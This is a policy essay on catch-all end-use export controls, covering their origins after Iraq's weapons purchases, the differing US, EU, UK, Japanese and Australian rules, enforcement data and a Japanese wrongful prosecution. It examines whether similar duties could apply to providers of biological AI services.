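# Catch-all end-use controls as a template for restricting biological AI services

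## What are catch-all controls, and why consider them for biological AI?

A catch-all control is an export rule that covers items not on any government list when they may be destined for a weapons programme. A company can ordinarily sell a pump, a filter or a common chemical abroad without permission. Under a catch-all control, it must first seek a licence or alert its government if it learns, from officials or on its own, that the buyer may want the item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and the European Union adopted broad rules of this kind in the first half of the 1990s, after Iraq had equipped its weapons programmes partly through ordinary trade. In 2002 the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items, included a catch-all in its public guidelines.

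Governments wrote those rules mainly for physical goods. Companies now sell access to AI models that explain laboratory methods, predict the shapes of proteins and propose new molecules. A service that speeds up vaccine research might also help someone who wants a weapon. A catch-all duty on those companies is one possible response. Whether it is a good one depends on the details of export law and on how much a seller can learn about a buyer.

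### Lists, licences and the gap they leave

Most exports need no permission. The exceptions are arms and dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. According to Héau, Maletta and Brockmann (2025) in *Export Control*, government officials can put a dual-use item on a control list if they judge that it could add significantly to military capabilities or to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An exporter must then apply for a licence before sending the listed item abroad. They give the example of triethanolamine, a chemical common in soap and cosmetics that is also a precursor of mustard gas. It is on the Australia Group's list, so a supplier of soap ingredients may have to apply for a licence to fill a foreign order.

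The licensing officer reviewing an application considers the end use (what the buyer will do with the item) and the end user (the person or organisation that will ultimately hold it, who may not be the one placing the order). The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out what officials should weigh: whether the stated end use is appropriate, whether a government has refused this end user before, whether the end user has diverted earlier shipments, and what part brokers play in the deal. Purpose therefore already matters a great deal in export licensing, but officials don't review it for unlisted items because they receive no application.

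A list also has to be precise, which leaves products just short of its specifications uncontrolled. In June 2002 the Group's participants lowered the threshold for fermenters, the tanks in which laboratories and factories grow microorganisms, from 100 litres to 20, according to the press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002). Until then, the agreed controls did not cover a 50-litre tank. Poitevin (2009), in *La clause « catch-all », un instrument de lutte contre la prolifération*, points out that an importer can order a product whose specifications fall slightly below the listed ones and upgrade it after delivery. He adds that updating a list requires consultations between governments that can last months or years, while new products keep reaching the market.

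Most items are on no control list. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), which explained the system on behalf of the US Commerce Department, reported that unlisted items made up more than 95 per cent of American exports. Listing far more of them would be a poor remedy. The Australia Group's published criteria for adding an item include whether a control would be economically and administratively practical. The United States had also been processing fewer individual licences, down from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999 by Nilsson's figures.

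Nilsson explains that a catch-all control fills the gap by applying to the end use or the end user instead of the equipment's capabilities. His example of a warning sign is a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer, because the order makes no sense for that business. Poitevin thinks the main novelty is that companies become legally bound to help the state spot weapons buyers, and can face prosecution if they neglect to ask for a licence. He considers this reasonable because industry is sometimes better placed than government to know what a technology can do and what a customer intends. But when the American rules began, exporters complained that they did not know which buyers worried the government, and officials set up a process for telling them.

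### How Iraq's purchases led to the rule

The Australia Group dates from the Iran–Iraq war. A United Nations mission had found that Iraq was using chemical weapons, and there was clear evidence that Iraq had bought many of the materials through legitimate trade, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. In April 1984 several countries began to require licences for certain chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers tried to exploit the differences. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985. The Group grew out of that meeting and began to address biological weapons at the start of the 1990s.

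Harmonised lists still did not cover ordinary goods. According to Nilsson, the United States had applied a catch-all to nuclear end uses since the early 1980s, and widened it after discovering that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 7 March 1991, a week after the fighting in the Gulf War stopped, the White House (1991) announced regulations for exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. Poitevin dates the American clause to 1990, calls it the first in the world, and gives Iraq's nuclear purchases as the reason. The dates differ mostly because Nilsson counts the older nuclear rule, but both accounts link the controls of the early 1990s to Iraq's use of unlisted goods for weapons.

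Germany tightened its export law in 1990 and again in 1992, after German companies had illegally sold sensitive items to Iraq and Libya. In Britain, it emerged that companies such as Matrix Churchill had sold arms and dual-use goods to Iraq with the government's endorsement. *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi, 2016) describes both scandals. A catch-all might not have prevented either one, since the German sales were already illegal and the British government had approved of its companies' trade. But the scandals probably made stricter laws easier to pass, and the EU included a catch-all in its first common regulation on dual-use goods in 1994.

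The Australia Group followed by adding a catch-all clause to its guidelines at its June 2002 Paris meeting, and announced that it was the first export control regime to include one in its public guidelines. Participants committed to require a licence when the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. They also committed to require exporters to notify the authorities if they are aware of such an intention themselves. The clause was originally in a separate section that applied only to participants, but by the 2015 version it had moved into the main guidelines, which the Group encourages every government to adopt. The Paris meeting also agreed, for the first time, to control intangible transfers of information and knowledge that could be used for such weapons. That decision matters for AI because AI services deliver text or data rather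 than physical goods.

None of this binds a company directly; its duties come from the national or EU law that puts the guidelines into effect. Brockmann (2025) explains in *The Australia Group at 40* that the Group decides by consensus, and its participants accept no legally binding obligations. After its June 2026 plenary, the Australia Group (2026), by then 42 countries and the EU, repeated that each participant keeps sovereign control over its own licensing and enforcement. When one participant refuses a licence for a listed item, the others promise to consult it before approving an essentially identical sale, but that promise does not cover refusals under catch-all rules. Participants may share news of those refusals, and the guidelines encourage it, but a buyer turned away by one country could in principle still succeed in another.

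### Three kinds of biological AI service

A biological AI service is access to a hosted AI model for biological work, or design work that a company does for a customer with such a model. A hosted model runs on computers the provider controls, while the customer sends requests and receives answers. The service may be paid or free.

The most familiar kind of biological AI service is a general AI model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, used for biology. A student who asks a chatbot to help chart the results of a plant-growth experiment, for example, is using one.

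Hosted biological design tools are more specialised. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, that predicts or proposes sequences, structures or functions. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead gives AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, as an example of a tool with one specific task. A university group might submit an enzyme's sequence to a website running such a model and get back a predicted structure.

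Finally, some firms design molecules or sequences to order. A detergent maker might ask for an enzyme that works in cold water. The design firm's scientists run the models and deliver a sequence, so the customer never uses the AI directly.

These services overlap. Halstead, writing soon after the EU passed its AI Act, describes general models that could take a request in plain language, choose and run a specialised tool, and translate the results back. He judged them too immature at the time to empower a novice. Much biological AI is also not provided as a service. When he wrote, the vast majority of leading biological tools were open source, so anyone could download, alter and run them. A duty on providers cannot restrict a model that is already on the user's machine, which limits what any version of the idea could achieve.

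### Why look at purpose instead of the tool?

The argument for a catch-all control starts from the fact that the same biological tool can be used for harmful or beneficial purposes. Halstead worries about tools that predict whether a virus could evade a vaccine, but vaccine developers want the same prediction so they can update their vaccines in time. He notes that biological tools already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy, and expects that governments will find it difficult to reduce misuse without interfering to some extent with benign use. A control list that included such a tool could require foreign vaccine laboratories to get a licence along with everyone else, while a list that omitted it would not require anyone to get one. A rule based on the purpose of use could, at least on paper, avoid restricting vaccine laboratories.

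A list entry for a fermenter can specify its volume, but it is also hard to say what an entry for an AI model should measure. Regulators have tried training computation. The American executive order in force when Halstead wrote set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and he found three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. He doubts that computation tracks risk as well in biological tools as it does in chatbots, because biological tools vary so much. A computation threshold could therefore cover a large harmless model and miss a small worrying one.

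Control lists also have to keep up with the technology. The Australia Group meets at most twice a year and needs consensus, while AI companies may release several new models between meetings. Brockmann explains that the technical characteristics that might define a list entry are often still changing in an emerging technology, and that governments hesitate to commit themselves because they fear losing economic opportunities. He adds that many prefer to talk to people working in the field and use catch-all controls when a particular export worries them. EUNPDC eLearning's *Summary and reflections on the future of export controls*, which covers AI and biotechnology among other fast-moving fields, also reports that states are increasingly using catch-alls. The Australia Group has said little publicly about AI. In a June 2026 statement, its chair said that participants had discussed the technology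 and noted "both its benefits and risks", but announced no control specific to AI.

The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) presents the Group's founding as an example of the leadership now needed against AI-enabled weapons threats. The parallel is fair for coordination, but in 1984 governments had a confirmed use of chemical weapons and good evidence of where the materials had come from, whereas the case for controlling biological AI rests largely on tests and expert judgement.

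### How much does AI help with biological misuse?

Halstead writes that thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch, so the question is how much AI adds to what people can do without it, and for whom.

The evidence on general models is mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Opus 5.5. The company treats the model as reaching its threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. This is a serious statement for a company to make about its own product, but it is a judgement about which risks to guard against and does not establish that a customer could complete a weapon.

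Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this more directly in a randomised trial with 153 participants and AI models from mid-2025. They found no significant gain from AI on their main measure of laboratory success. That result is reassuring about those models but less so about models more than a year newer, and a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. The trial and the system card therefore do not contradict each other, and neither establishes how much a current model would help a beginner in the laboratory.

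Specialised design tools raise a different worry. Halstead is concerned that some of them might help capable people design pathogens more transmissible or more deadly than any now known. He thinks novices are unlikely to use these tools successfully, because doing so takes both scientific knowledge and programming skill. In his view, most biological tools pose limited risk, but when he wrote he knew of no published risk assessment of them. Better evidence will be hard to get, since testing whether a tool can design something dangerous may mean producing the design and checking it in a laboratory.

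This is a weak justification for licensing every biological use of AI, but a stronger one for a duty that applies only when something about a particular customer points towards weapons, as long as providers can recognise the signs.

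## How does a catch-all duty work in practice?

Paragraph 7 of the Australia Group guidelines is the catch-all, and it has two clauses. One applies when the government warns an exporter, and the other, which has a higher threshold, applies to what the exporter finds out for itself. National laws mostly follow the same pattern, but the variations matter a lot to a company that is unsure about a customer.

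### The two clauses of paragraph 7

The first clause contains the informed trigger. A government that adopts the guidelines agrees to require a licence when its authorities inform an exporter that all or part of an order of unlisted items "may be intended" for use in connection with chemical or biological weapons activities. The requirement applies whatever the exporter thinks of the customer.

The second clause contains the awareness trigger. If the exporter is itself aware that unlisted items "are intended" to contribute to such activities, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. A company that reports a customer may therefore still be allowed to export without a licence.

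The guidelines do not explain why a possibility is enough in the first clause but not in the second. The most likely reason is that governments and exporters have different information. A government may have intelligence about a buyer, a record of refused licences or a warning from abroad, and it can limit its notices to the few sales this information points to. An exporter usually has only an order form and some emails. Almost any pump or filter could conceivably end up in a weapons laboratory, so a duty to report every possibility would cover most of a supplier's catalogue and give licensing offices far more reports than they could use.

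The consequences probably differ for a similar reason. Officials who inform an exporter have already looked at the case and decided it deserves a licensing review. When the exporter reports a concern, no official has looked at the case yet, and the company may have misread a harmless customer. The second clause lets officials check before they impose a licence requirement.

Paragraph 7 places no duty on an exporter that has doubts but is not aware of any weapons use. The exporter can contact the authorities voluntarily, and if they share its doubts they can issue a notice under the first clause. But a company that wants the sale has a reason not to ask too many questions, because learning of a weapons use would create the duty. Governments have dealt with this in two main ways. Britain, Australia and more than half of the EU's member states have extended the duty to exporters who merely have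 grounds for suspicion, while the United States has adopted a broad definition of knowledge.

### How national laws differ

The American rule for chemical and biological weapons is section 744.4 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use exports and are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an exporter needs a licence if it knows an item will be used to design, produce, stockpile or maintain such weapons. The rule also covers resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. BIS's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) removed an earlier limit on destinations, so the rule now applies to weapons work anywhere in the world, including in friendly countries.

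Under Section 744.4, an exporter with knowledge of a weapons end use needs a licence. The exporter does not first notify officials and wait to hear whether one is required. Nor can it use any licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain items without applying. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering the specific end use, how much the item would add to a weapons effort, the importing country's non-proliferation record, any assurances from the buyer and whether a contract already existed. It must refuse if it concludes that the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons.

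BIS can also trigger the duty itself, by sending one company a specific notice or by amending the regulations to inform everyone at once. It can do so when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used in or diverted to weapons work, which is a lower bar than the knowledge that binds an exporter acting alone. A specific notice can cover a single shipment, or specified items going to a named end user. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give such a notice or direct someone else to give it. The official may give it orally, but must follow up within two working days with a signed written notice, which exporters call an is-informed letter. This process can be much faster than changing a control list. A company that has the relevant knowledge is bound by the duty even if it has received no letter.

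The EU's version is closer to paragraph 7. Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires an authorisation when the national authority has informed the exporter that unlisted dual-use items "are or may be intended" for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. An exporter who is aware of such an intention must notify the authority, which decides whether the export needs an authorisation. The article also covers some conventional military uses, chiefly in countries under an arms embargo. Its long list of weapons-related activities includes detecting and identifying chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so on a literal reading it could cover gas detectors for a civil defence agency. In cases like that, it is useful that the authority can let a reported export proceed.

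Article 4 also lets each member state require an authorisation when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a weapons use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists fifteen countries that have taken up this option, including Austria, Italy and Sweden. Eleven have not, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. Belgium has done so in part, through rules in its Flemish and Walloon regions. A suspicious order can therefore need an authorisation in Austria but not in France, although the same EU regulation applies in both.

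After leaving the EU, Britain kept an earlier version of the EU article, under which the Secretary of State informs exporters and receives their notifications. *NTE 2021/12* (2021), a British government notice to exporters, explains that the EU's 2021 regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland. Britain's Export Control Order 2008 also applies when an exporter has grounds for suspecting that its goods will serve a weapons purpose. The exporter may still go ahead if it makes all reasonable enquiries and these satisfy it that the goods will not be used that way.

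Japan's catch-all is part of the licensing system under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Whether it applies depends on what an exporter has learned from the contract, other documents or the customer, and the end user's involvement in weapons work counts as a separate warning from the intended use of the goods. Australia's Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995 has the lowest threshold of the five, because it forbids anyone from supplying goods without a permit if they reasonably suspect that the goods "may" go to a weapons programme.

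| Jurisdiction and rule | Trigger | Mental state | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: EAR section 744.4 | Use in chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or in certain plants for chemical weapons precursors | Knows, which includes awareness of a high probability; or BIS has told the exporter | Obtain a licence | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations; administrative penalties; loss of export privileges |
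| European Union: Regulation 2021/821, Article 4 | Use connected with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or their missiles; some military uses | Authority has told the exporter; exporter is aware; in some member states, exporter has grounds for suspicion | Told: obtain a licence. Aware: notify and let the authority decide. Suspects: obtain a licence where national law requires it | Each member state sets its own |
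| United Kingdom: retained EU Article 4 and Export Control Order 2008 | Much the same as in the EU | Secretary of State has told the exporter; exporter is aware; exporter has grounds for suspicion | Told: obtain a licence. Aware: notify. Suspects: obtain a licence unless reasonable enquiries settle the doubt | Up to 10 years in prison for deliberate evasion |
| Japan: Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Use in weapons of mass destruction, or an end user involved in developing them | Ministry has told the exporter; or exporter has learned of the use or the user's involvement | Obtain a licence | Prison and fines |
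| Australia: Weapons of Mass Destruction Act 1995 | Use in a weapons of mass destruction programme | Believes or suspects on reasonable grounds | Do not supply or export without a permit | Up to 8 years in prison |

The American maximum for criminal cases comes from PolicyRisk, a reference site on regulation. BIS has also warned industry about loss of export privileges, in statements quoted by the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025). That could hurt a company that earns most of its revenue abroad more than a fine would. The European Union requires only that national penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so a German and a Latvian exporter can face different punishments for the same breach. Exporters of dual-use items must also keep records for at least five years, including the end use and end user if known, and hand them over on request. These records can later help show what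 a company knew when it shipped.

### What counts as knowledge in American law

The EAR define "know" in section 744.4 broadly enough to cover a company that has no proof of a weapons programme. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) explains that a company has knowledge of a circumstance if it is sure that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it is aware of a "high probability" of either. The definition doesn't specify a percentage for "high probability".

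BIS can infer awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it already had, such as an email from the buyer that mentions a weapons institute. It can also infer awareness if the company deliberately avoided learning facts, for example by leaving the end-use question off an order form because earlier answers had been awkward. The definition thus removes much of the advantage that paragraph 7 seems to give to an exporter who would rather not ask.

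The "high probability" wording has been in the EAR since 1996. NYU Compliance & Enforcement traces it to American anti-bribery law, which uses the same concept for companies whose foreign agents pay bribes on their behalf. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have put more weight on what a sensible exporter in the same position would have realised. The old wording remained, and BIS quoted it in a 2025 settlement.

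The Cadence settlement shows what sort of evidence can add up to a high probability. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American seller of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in a criminal case and settled with BIS over sales to China, paying $140 million in total. In February 2015 the United States had put China's National University of Defense Technology on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Cadence continued to do unlicensed business through a buyer called Central South CAD Center. BIS concluded that Cadence had reason to know that this buyer was an alias of the university.

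NYU Compliance & Enforcement lists evidence from across Cadence. The buyer's address closely matched one on the university's campus. Sales staff in China sent invitations to the buyer's employees at university email addresses, and technical staff installed hardware at university sites. The finance department could find no internet presence or credit history for the buyer. BIS did not allege that Cadence's one-person export compliance team knew all this. In US enforcement practice, authorities can combine what different employees know and attribute the total to the company.

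In January 2019, Cadence asked the buyer for a letter confirming that no prohibited end use or end user was involved. The letter did not protect Cadence, because a buyer's own assurance does little to rebut evidence that the buyer is a front.

The case helps explain the definition of knowledge, but it is an imperfect guide to section 744.4. It turned on the buyer's real identity, as Entity List restrictions do, and an address or an email domain can do much to establish that. A catch-all for biological weapons also depends on what the buyer will do with the item. An exporter could identify a research institute correctly and still not know whether its next project was a vaccine or a weapon.

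### How red flags create a duty to ask

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance addresses what exporters should do when they have doubts that do not yet amount to knowledge. It is organised around red flags, which are unusual facts about a customer or an order that suggest an improper end use, end user or destination. Examples include a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a product that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer who refuses routine installation or training, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

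Without a red flag, an exporter may take the customer's word. Under the guidance, it then has "no affirmative duty" to inquire or verify, unless another part of the regulations expressly requires it. Despite the guidance's title, companies need not investigate every customer the way a bank does when someone opens an account. This keeps down the cost of ordinary trade, but a buyer with a plausible story and an unremarkable order may face no questions.

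When a company receives information that raises a red flag, it must look into the suspicious circumstances and then reconsider everything it knows, including the answers it received. The sale can go ahead if there is a satisfactory explanation, but a company that ships without one risks a finding that it had knowledge all along. A company that still has concerns should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, normally in a licence application, and wait.

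Under the guidance, a company also should not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. A policy of avoiding bad news would usually count against the company in an enforcement case. The guidance also calls for a procedure for passing doubts up to senior people, because BIS may attribute an employee's knowledge to the company even if the employee never told a manager.

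BIS has expanded its list of red flags to 29, although it has suspended the last one, on customers' ownership, until November 2026. Many of the later additions concern advanced chips and the factories that make them, and none is specific to biology. A company that sells laboratory equipment therefore has to rely on the general warning signs and its own sense of what a normal order looks like.

### One order, step by step

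Suppose an American company makes a 15-litre fermenter for university laboratories. Its capacity is below the Australia Group's 20-litre threshold, so the company can ordinarily sell it abroad without a licence.

A foreign trading firm orders one. It says its customer is a dairy that wants to test yoghurt cultures, but it avoids questions about where the work will take place. It turns down the installation and training that most buyers want, and gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final destination. All three facts match red flags on BIS's list, but they do not yet amount to knowledge of a weapons use. A reseller might be just as secretive to stop the manufacturer from selling to the dairy directly. Still, the manufacturer can no longer rely on the firm's word.

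The sales manager asks for the dairy's name, a contact there and the address where the fermenter will operate. The trading firm replies with a signed statement that the use is civilian. After two reminders, it also sends an address. One of the company's service engineers recognises the address from a government warning. It belongs to an institute that officials believe is working on biological weapons.

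The company must now reconsider the whole order. The signed statement does not explain the address or the story about the dairy, and the company cannot ignore the engineer's information on the grounds that only she had it. The facts indicate a high probability that the fermenter will be used for weapons work, so shipping it without a licence would probably violate section 744.4.

The company stops the shipment and sends BIS a licence application with the emails, the statement and the engineer's account. It could lawfully cancel the order instead, but then BIS might never hear about the buyer, who could try another supplier the next day. Officials compare the application with what they know about the institute, decide that the fermenter would make a material contribution to its weapons work, and refuse the licence.

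Suppose instead that the address belongs to the dairy's own pilot plant. The plant manager confirms the order when the company calls. She explains that nobody wanted the training because her staff already use the same model, and that the forwarder will deliver to the plant. The red flags now have an innocent explanation, so the company can ship the fermenter without a licence, and BIS never hears about the order. But if BIS had already sent the company an is-informed letter covering sales to this trading firm, the company would need a licence however convincing the plant manager was, and her explanation would become part of the application.

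In a third case, the trading firm never sends an address and the original doubts remain unresolved. Under BIS's guidance, the American company should drop the sale or apply for a licence. In the EU, the exporter's duty would depend on its country. An Austrian company with grounds for suspecting a weapons use would need an authorisation. A French company that had the same grounds but was not actually aware of such a use would have no duty under Article 4 unless the French authorities had already contacted it.

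## How well have catch-all controls worked for physical goods?

Governments use catch-all controls to stop exports, but not often. EU countries issued 161 authorisations for unlisted items in 2024, and in 2025 British officials stopped unlisted goods from leaving the country in 77 cases. These figures are poor evidence of how many weapons programmes went without something they needed, because there is no record of buyers who gave up or of dangerous shipments that nobody questioned. The figures also combine chemical and biological weapons with other military uses, so they can't show a success rate for biological controls.

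### How often governments use the power

EU countries recorded 133,470 authorisations and notifications for dual-use exports in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Most were uses of general authorisations, which let companies ship certain items to certain countries if they meet standing conditions. Another 18,549 were individual export licences, each covering one exporter and one foreign buyer. The country figures in an accompanying Commission staff document add up to 161 authorisations for unlisted items, which is about 0.1 per cent of the total, or one for every 115 individual licences.

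The report's figure for "Other/non-listed items" appears to greatly overstate the importance of catch-all controls. These items accounted for €3.2 billion of individual authorisations, or 9 per cent of their value, but €2.9 billion of that appears to come from exports that France and Spain licensed under national measures. Such measures cover items that a country has chosen to control although they are not on the EU's list. The 161 authorisations for unlisted items were worth about €263 million, and France's 13 made up more than half of that.

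Even the 161 probably include cases unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. The EU's reporting guidelines, which the trade-compliance company Respectus reproduces, use "catch-all" for controls under four articles of the regulation. These are Article 4, which includes provisions on conventional military uses, and three others that cover matters such as surveillance technology, public security and human rights.

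In another respect, 161 is too low, because it leaves out catch-all reviews that ended in a refusal or a finding that no licence was needed. The European Commission (2025) counted 487 refusals of dual-use exports by EU governments in 2024, down from 568 in 2021. Refusals under Article 4 belong in that total, but the annual report does not separate them from refusals of listed items. Refusals are unusual for listed items too. *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020), a slide presentation about the Group, describes the refusal rate in most participating countries as very low.

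The EU data also have gaps. Veronica Vella, a researcher at the University of Liège, noted in a comment on an earlier edition that some figures were estimates because not all member states collect and publish the data. The Commission has since agreed common reporting guidelines with the member states, but "not available" still appears many times in the 2024 tables.

For catch-all controls, Britain counts the cases in which customs stopped goods, rather than licences. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 77 such cases in 2025, all involving a risk that unlisted goods would serve an illicit military use or a weapons of mass destruction programme. It does not give separate figures for the two. Exporters made 14,849 applications for standard individual licences that year, so there was about one stop for every 190 applications. This ratio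 gives a rough sense of scale rather than a share of licensing, because a company whose goods customs stopped may never have applied for a licence.

The British figure has also fallen by half. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported 157 such cases for 2022. The drop could reflect fewer dangerous orders, weaker intelligence or more careful exporters. Sanctions might also have contributed, because a product on a sanctions list no longer needs a catch-all to stop it. The government's totals do not show which explanation is right.

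### Why similar laws produce different numbers

In 2024, EU countries where suspicion alone triggers the duty did not clearly issue more authorisations for unlisted items than those that require actual awareness. The table compares eight countries, using licensing data from the European Commission and the national rules that the Official Journal of the European Union published in May 2026.

| Country | Is suspicion enough? | Individual export licences, 2024 | Authorisations for unlisted items, 2024 |
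|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | Yes | 526 | 48 |
| Denmark | Yes | 497 | 9 |
| Sweden | Yes | 705 | 9 |
| Italy | Yes | 1,326 | 6 |
| Austria | Yes | 529 | 0 |
| France | No | 2,952 | 13 |
| Netherlands | No | 611 | 5 |
| Germany | No | 5,924 | 0 |

Czechia issued one authorisation for unlisted items for every 11 individual licences. Its broad trigger may partly explain this, but Austria, which has a similar trigger and granted almost the same number of individual licences, reported no authorisations for unlisted items. France, which lacks that trigger, reported more of these authorisations than Denmark, Sweden or Italy.

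Twelve countries reported no authorisations for unlisted items or marked the category as not applicable. The most surprising of these is Germany, which reported none even though it granted more individual licences than any other member state. German officials may still have used the catch-all. An exporter that asks about a doubtful buyer may be refused or drop the order, and neither would count as an authorisation. Germany might also record catch-all cases under another heading.

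Differences in what companies sell and where they sell it could explain part of this variation. Staffing and officials' habits probably matter too. In 2024, the EU had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff directly administering dual-use controls, an average of about 15 per country. With so few people, one active team or one good source of intelligence could noticeably change a country's total.

Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. EU countries reported 270 infringements of dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. Companies may have broken the rules more often, or authorities may have become better at detecting violations. The totals combine listed and unlisted items, so the increase cannot show whether catch-all enforcement improved.

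A determined buyer can exploit these differences by ordering from a country that rarely questions orders, since the Australia Group's promise to consult does not cover catch-all refusals. Romania's National Agency for Export Controls acknowledged in its 2005 history of the Group that effective cooperation depends on participants' commitment and the strength of their national measures. The 2024 figures suggest that national practice still varies widely.

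### Stopped shipments and few convictions

In Britain, officials appear to catch many of the suspicious exports themselves. The UK government lists the 77 cases among the enforcement activities of customs, the Border Force and prosecutors, and describes them as goods that officials stopped from leaving the country and brought within export controls. In most of these cases, the exporter had probably seen nothing wrong with the buyer or had not acted on its doubts. Customs officers may have had a tip from an intelligence agency or noticed something odd in the paperwork. The count probably excludes suspicious orders that exporters turned down on their own.

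If so, the informed trigger accounts for most of the success that Britain can measure, and its effectiveness depends on the quality of the government's information about buyers. The 77 cases are also evidence that a catch-all can work when officials have that information, because without the rule they would have had less power to hold unlisted goods.

Criminal convictions are much rarer than stops, and the government's table for 2021 to 2025 lists only two. In 2024 a court imposed an £80,000 penalty on EDM Limited for exporting military training or simulation equipment to Qatar. In 2022 VWR International pleaded guilty to exporting 4 kilograms of sodium sulphide to Pakistan without a licence. The chemical has ordinary industrial uses but is also on the Australia Group's list of chemical weapons precursors. The court reduced a £1,000 fine to £660 for the early plea and added £2,650.50 in costs.

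Both companies had exported listed items, so neither conviction is an example of a catch-all working. The government's table does not record what VWR knew about its customer or how the authorities discovered the export. Under section 68(1) of the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979, prosecutors did not have to prove that the company intended to break the law.

The case would have been harder to prove if the chemical had been unlisted. Unless officials had already told the company that it needed a licence, prosecutors would have had to show what the company knew or suspected about a weapons use, not just that it lacked a licence for a listed chemical. Employees may never have written their suspicions down, and a foreign buyer can lie. This probably helps explain why neither conviction involved unlisted goods.

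Catch-all controls can work without producing convictions, so a lack of convictions doesn't prove that they have failed. For example, customs officers might stop a pump at a port and tell an unsuspecting manufacturer that it now needs a licence. Keeping the pump in Britain would be a good outcome, but it wouldn't appear in the conviction table because the manufacturer has committed no offence.

The table also leaves out cases that ended without a trial. In 2025 four companies paid about £4.3 million in total to settle cases over unlicensed exports of military or dual-use goods, which kept the cases from going to prosecutors. Ten criminal investigations were also under way that year, and four of them were awaiting trial.

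Inspections give more information about listed items than about catch-alls. British inspectors mainly visit companies that already hold certain kinds of export licence, and they made 383 checks in 2025. In 19 of 78 first-time checks they found significant errors, such as shipping goods the licence did not cover. These companies at least knew that export controls applied to them. A firm that sells only unlisted equipment may have no licence to inspect, so these checks cannot show how well such firms watch for buyers who might use their equipment to make weapons.

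### A wrongful accusation over spray dryers

Export controls can also fail by harming people who have done nothing wrong. This happened at Ohkawara Kakohki, a company near Tokyo that makes spray dryers. These machines turn a liquid into powder by spraying it into hot air. Food and drug manufacturers use them, but a weapons programme could use one to dry bacteria into a powder fine enough to inhale.

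In March 2020 Tokyo police arrested the company's president, Masaaki Okawara, and two other men, Junji Shimada and Shizuo Aishima. The police alleged that the company had exported a spray dryer without permission, according to The Japan Times (June 2025). Prosecutors charged all three men and the company itself. Okawara and Shimada spent almost a year in detention. Aishima developed stomach cancer in custody and died in February 2021, aged 72.

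Prosecutors dropped the case five months later, just before the first hearing. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese organisation that studies security trade controls, writes in its commentary on the later court ruling that prosecutors had come to doubt whether the control covered the dryer.

The dispute was about whether Ohkawara's spray dryer was a listed item, so the authorities did not have to show that the buyer wanted a weapon. The Australia Group's list includes spray dryers that meet several technical criteria, one of which is that the user can sterilise or disinfect the machine in place. That feature matters because dangerous bacteria left inside could infect whoever opened it. The police thought that the dryer qualified, and the company disagreed.

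The company, the two surviving men and Aishima's family sued, and the Tokyo District Court ruled in their favour on 27 December 2023. According to Jiji Press (2024), the court found that the police had no reasonable grounds for the arrests and that prosecutors had not investigated properly before bringing charges. If the authorities had followed up the company's explanation, they could easily have found that the control did not cover the dryer. The court also found that an interviewer had pretended to make the corrections Shimada asked for in his statement, and then had him sign it.

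Both sides appealed. On 28 May 2025 the Tokyo High Court upheld the ruling and raised the damages by about 4 million yen to about 166 million yen, according to The Nation Thailand's *High Court orders Japan, Tokyo Govts to compensate over probe* (2025). The court awarded about 151 million yen of this to the company. The judgment is now final.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department (2025) published a review of its investigation in August 2025. The Japan Times (August 2025) reported that the police admitted a "serious mistake", and that information unfavourable to the case had not reached senior officers. TV Asahi (2026) reported that Aishima's family sued the state in April 2026 over the responsibility of the judges.

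The courts mostly criticized how police and prosecutors behaved, and a clearer rule might not have stopped them. But the control's wording was open to dispute, and CISTEC committees asked for changes to it in 2023 and 2024.

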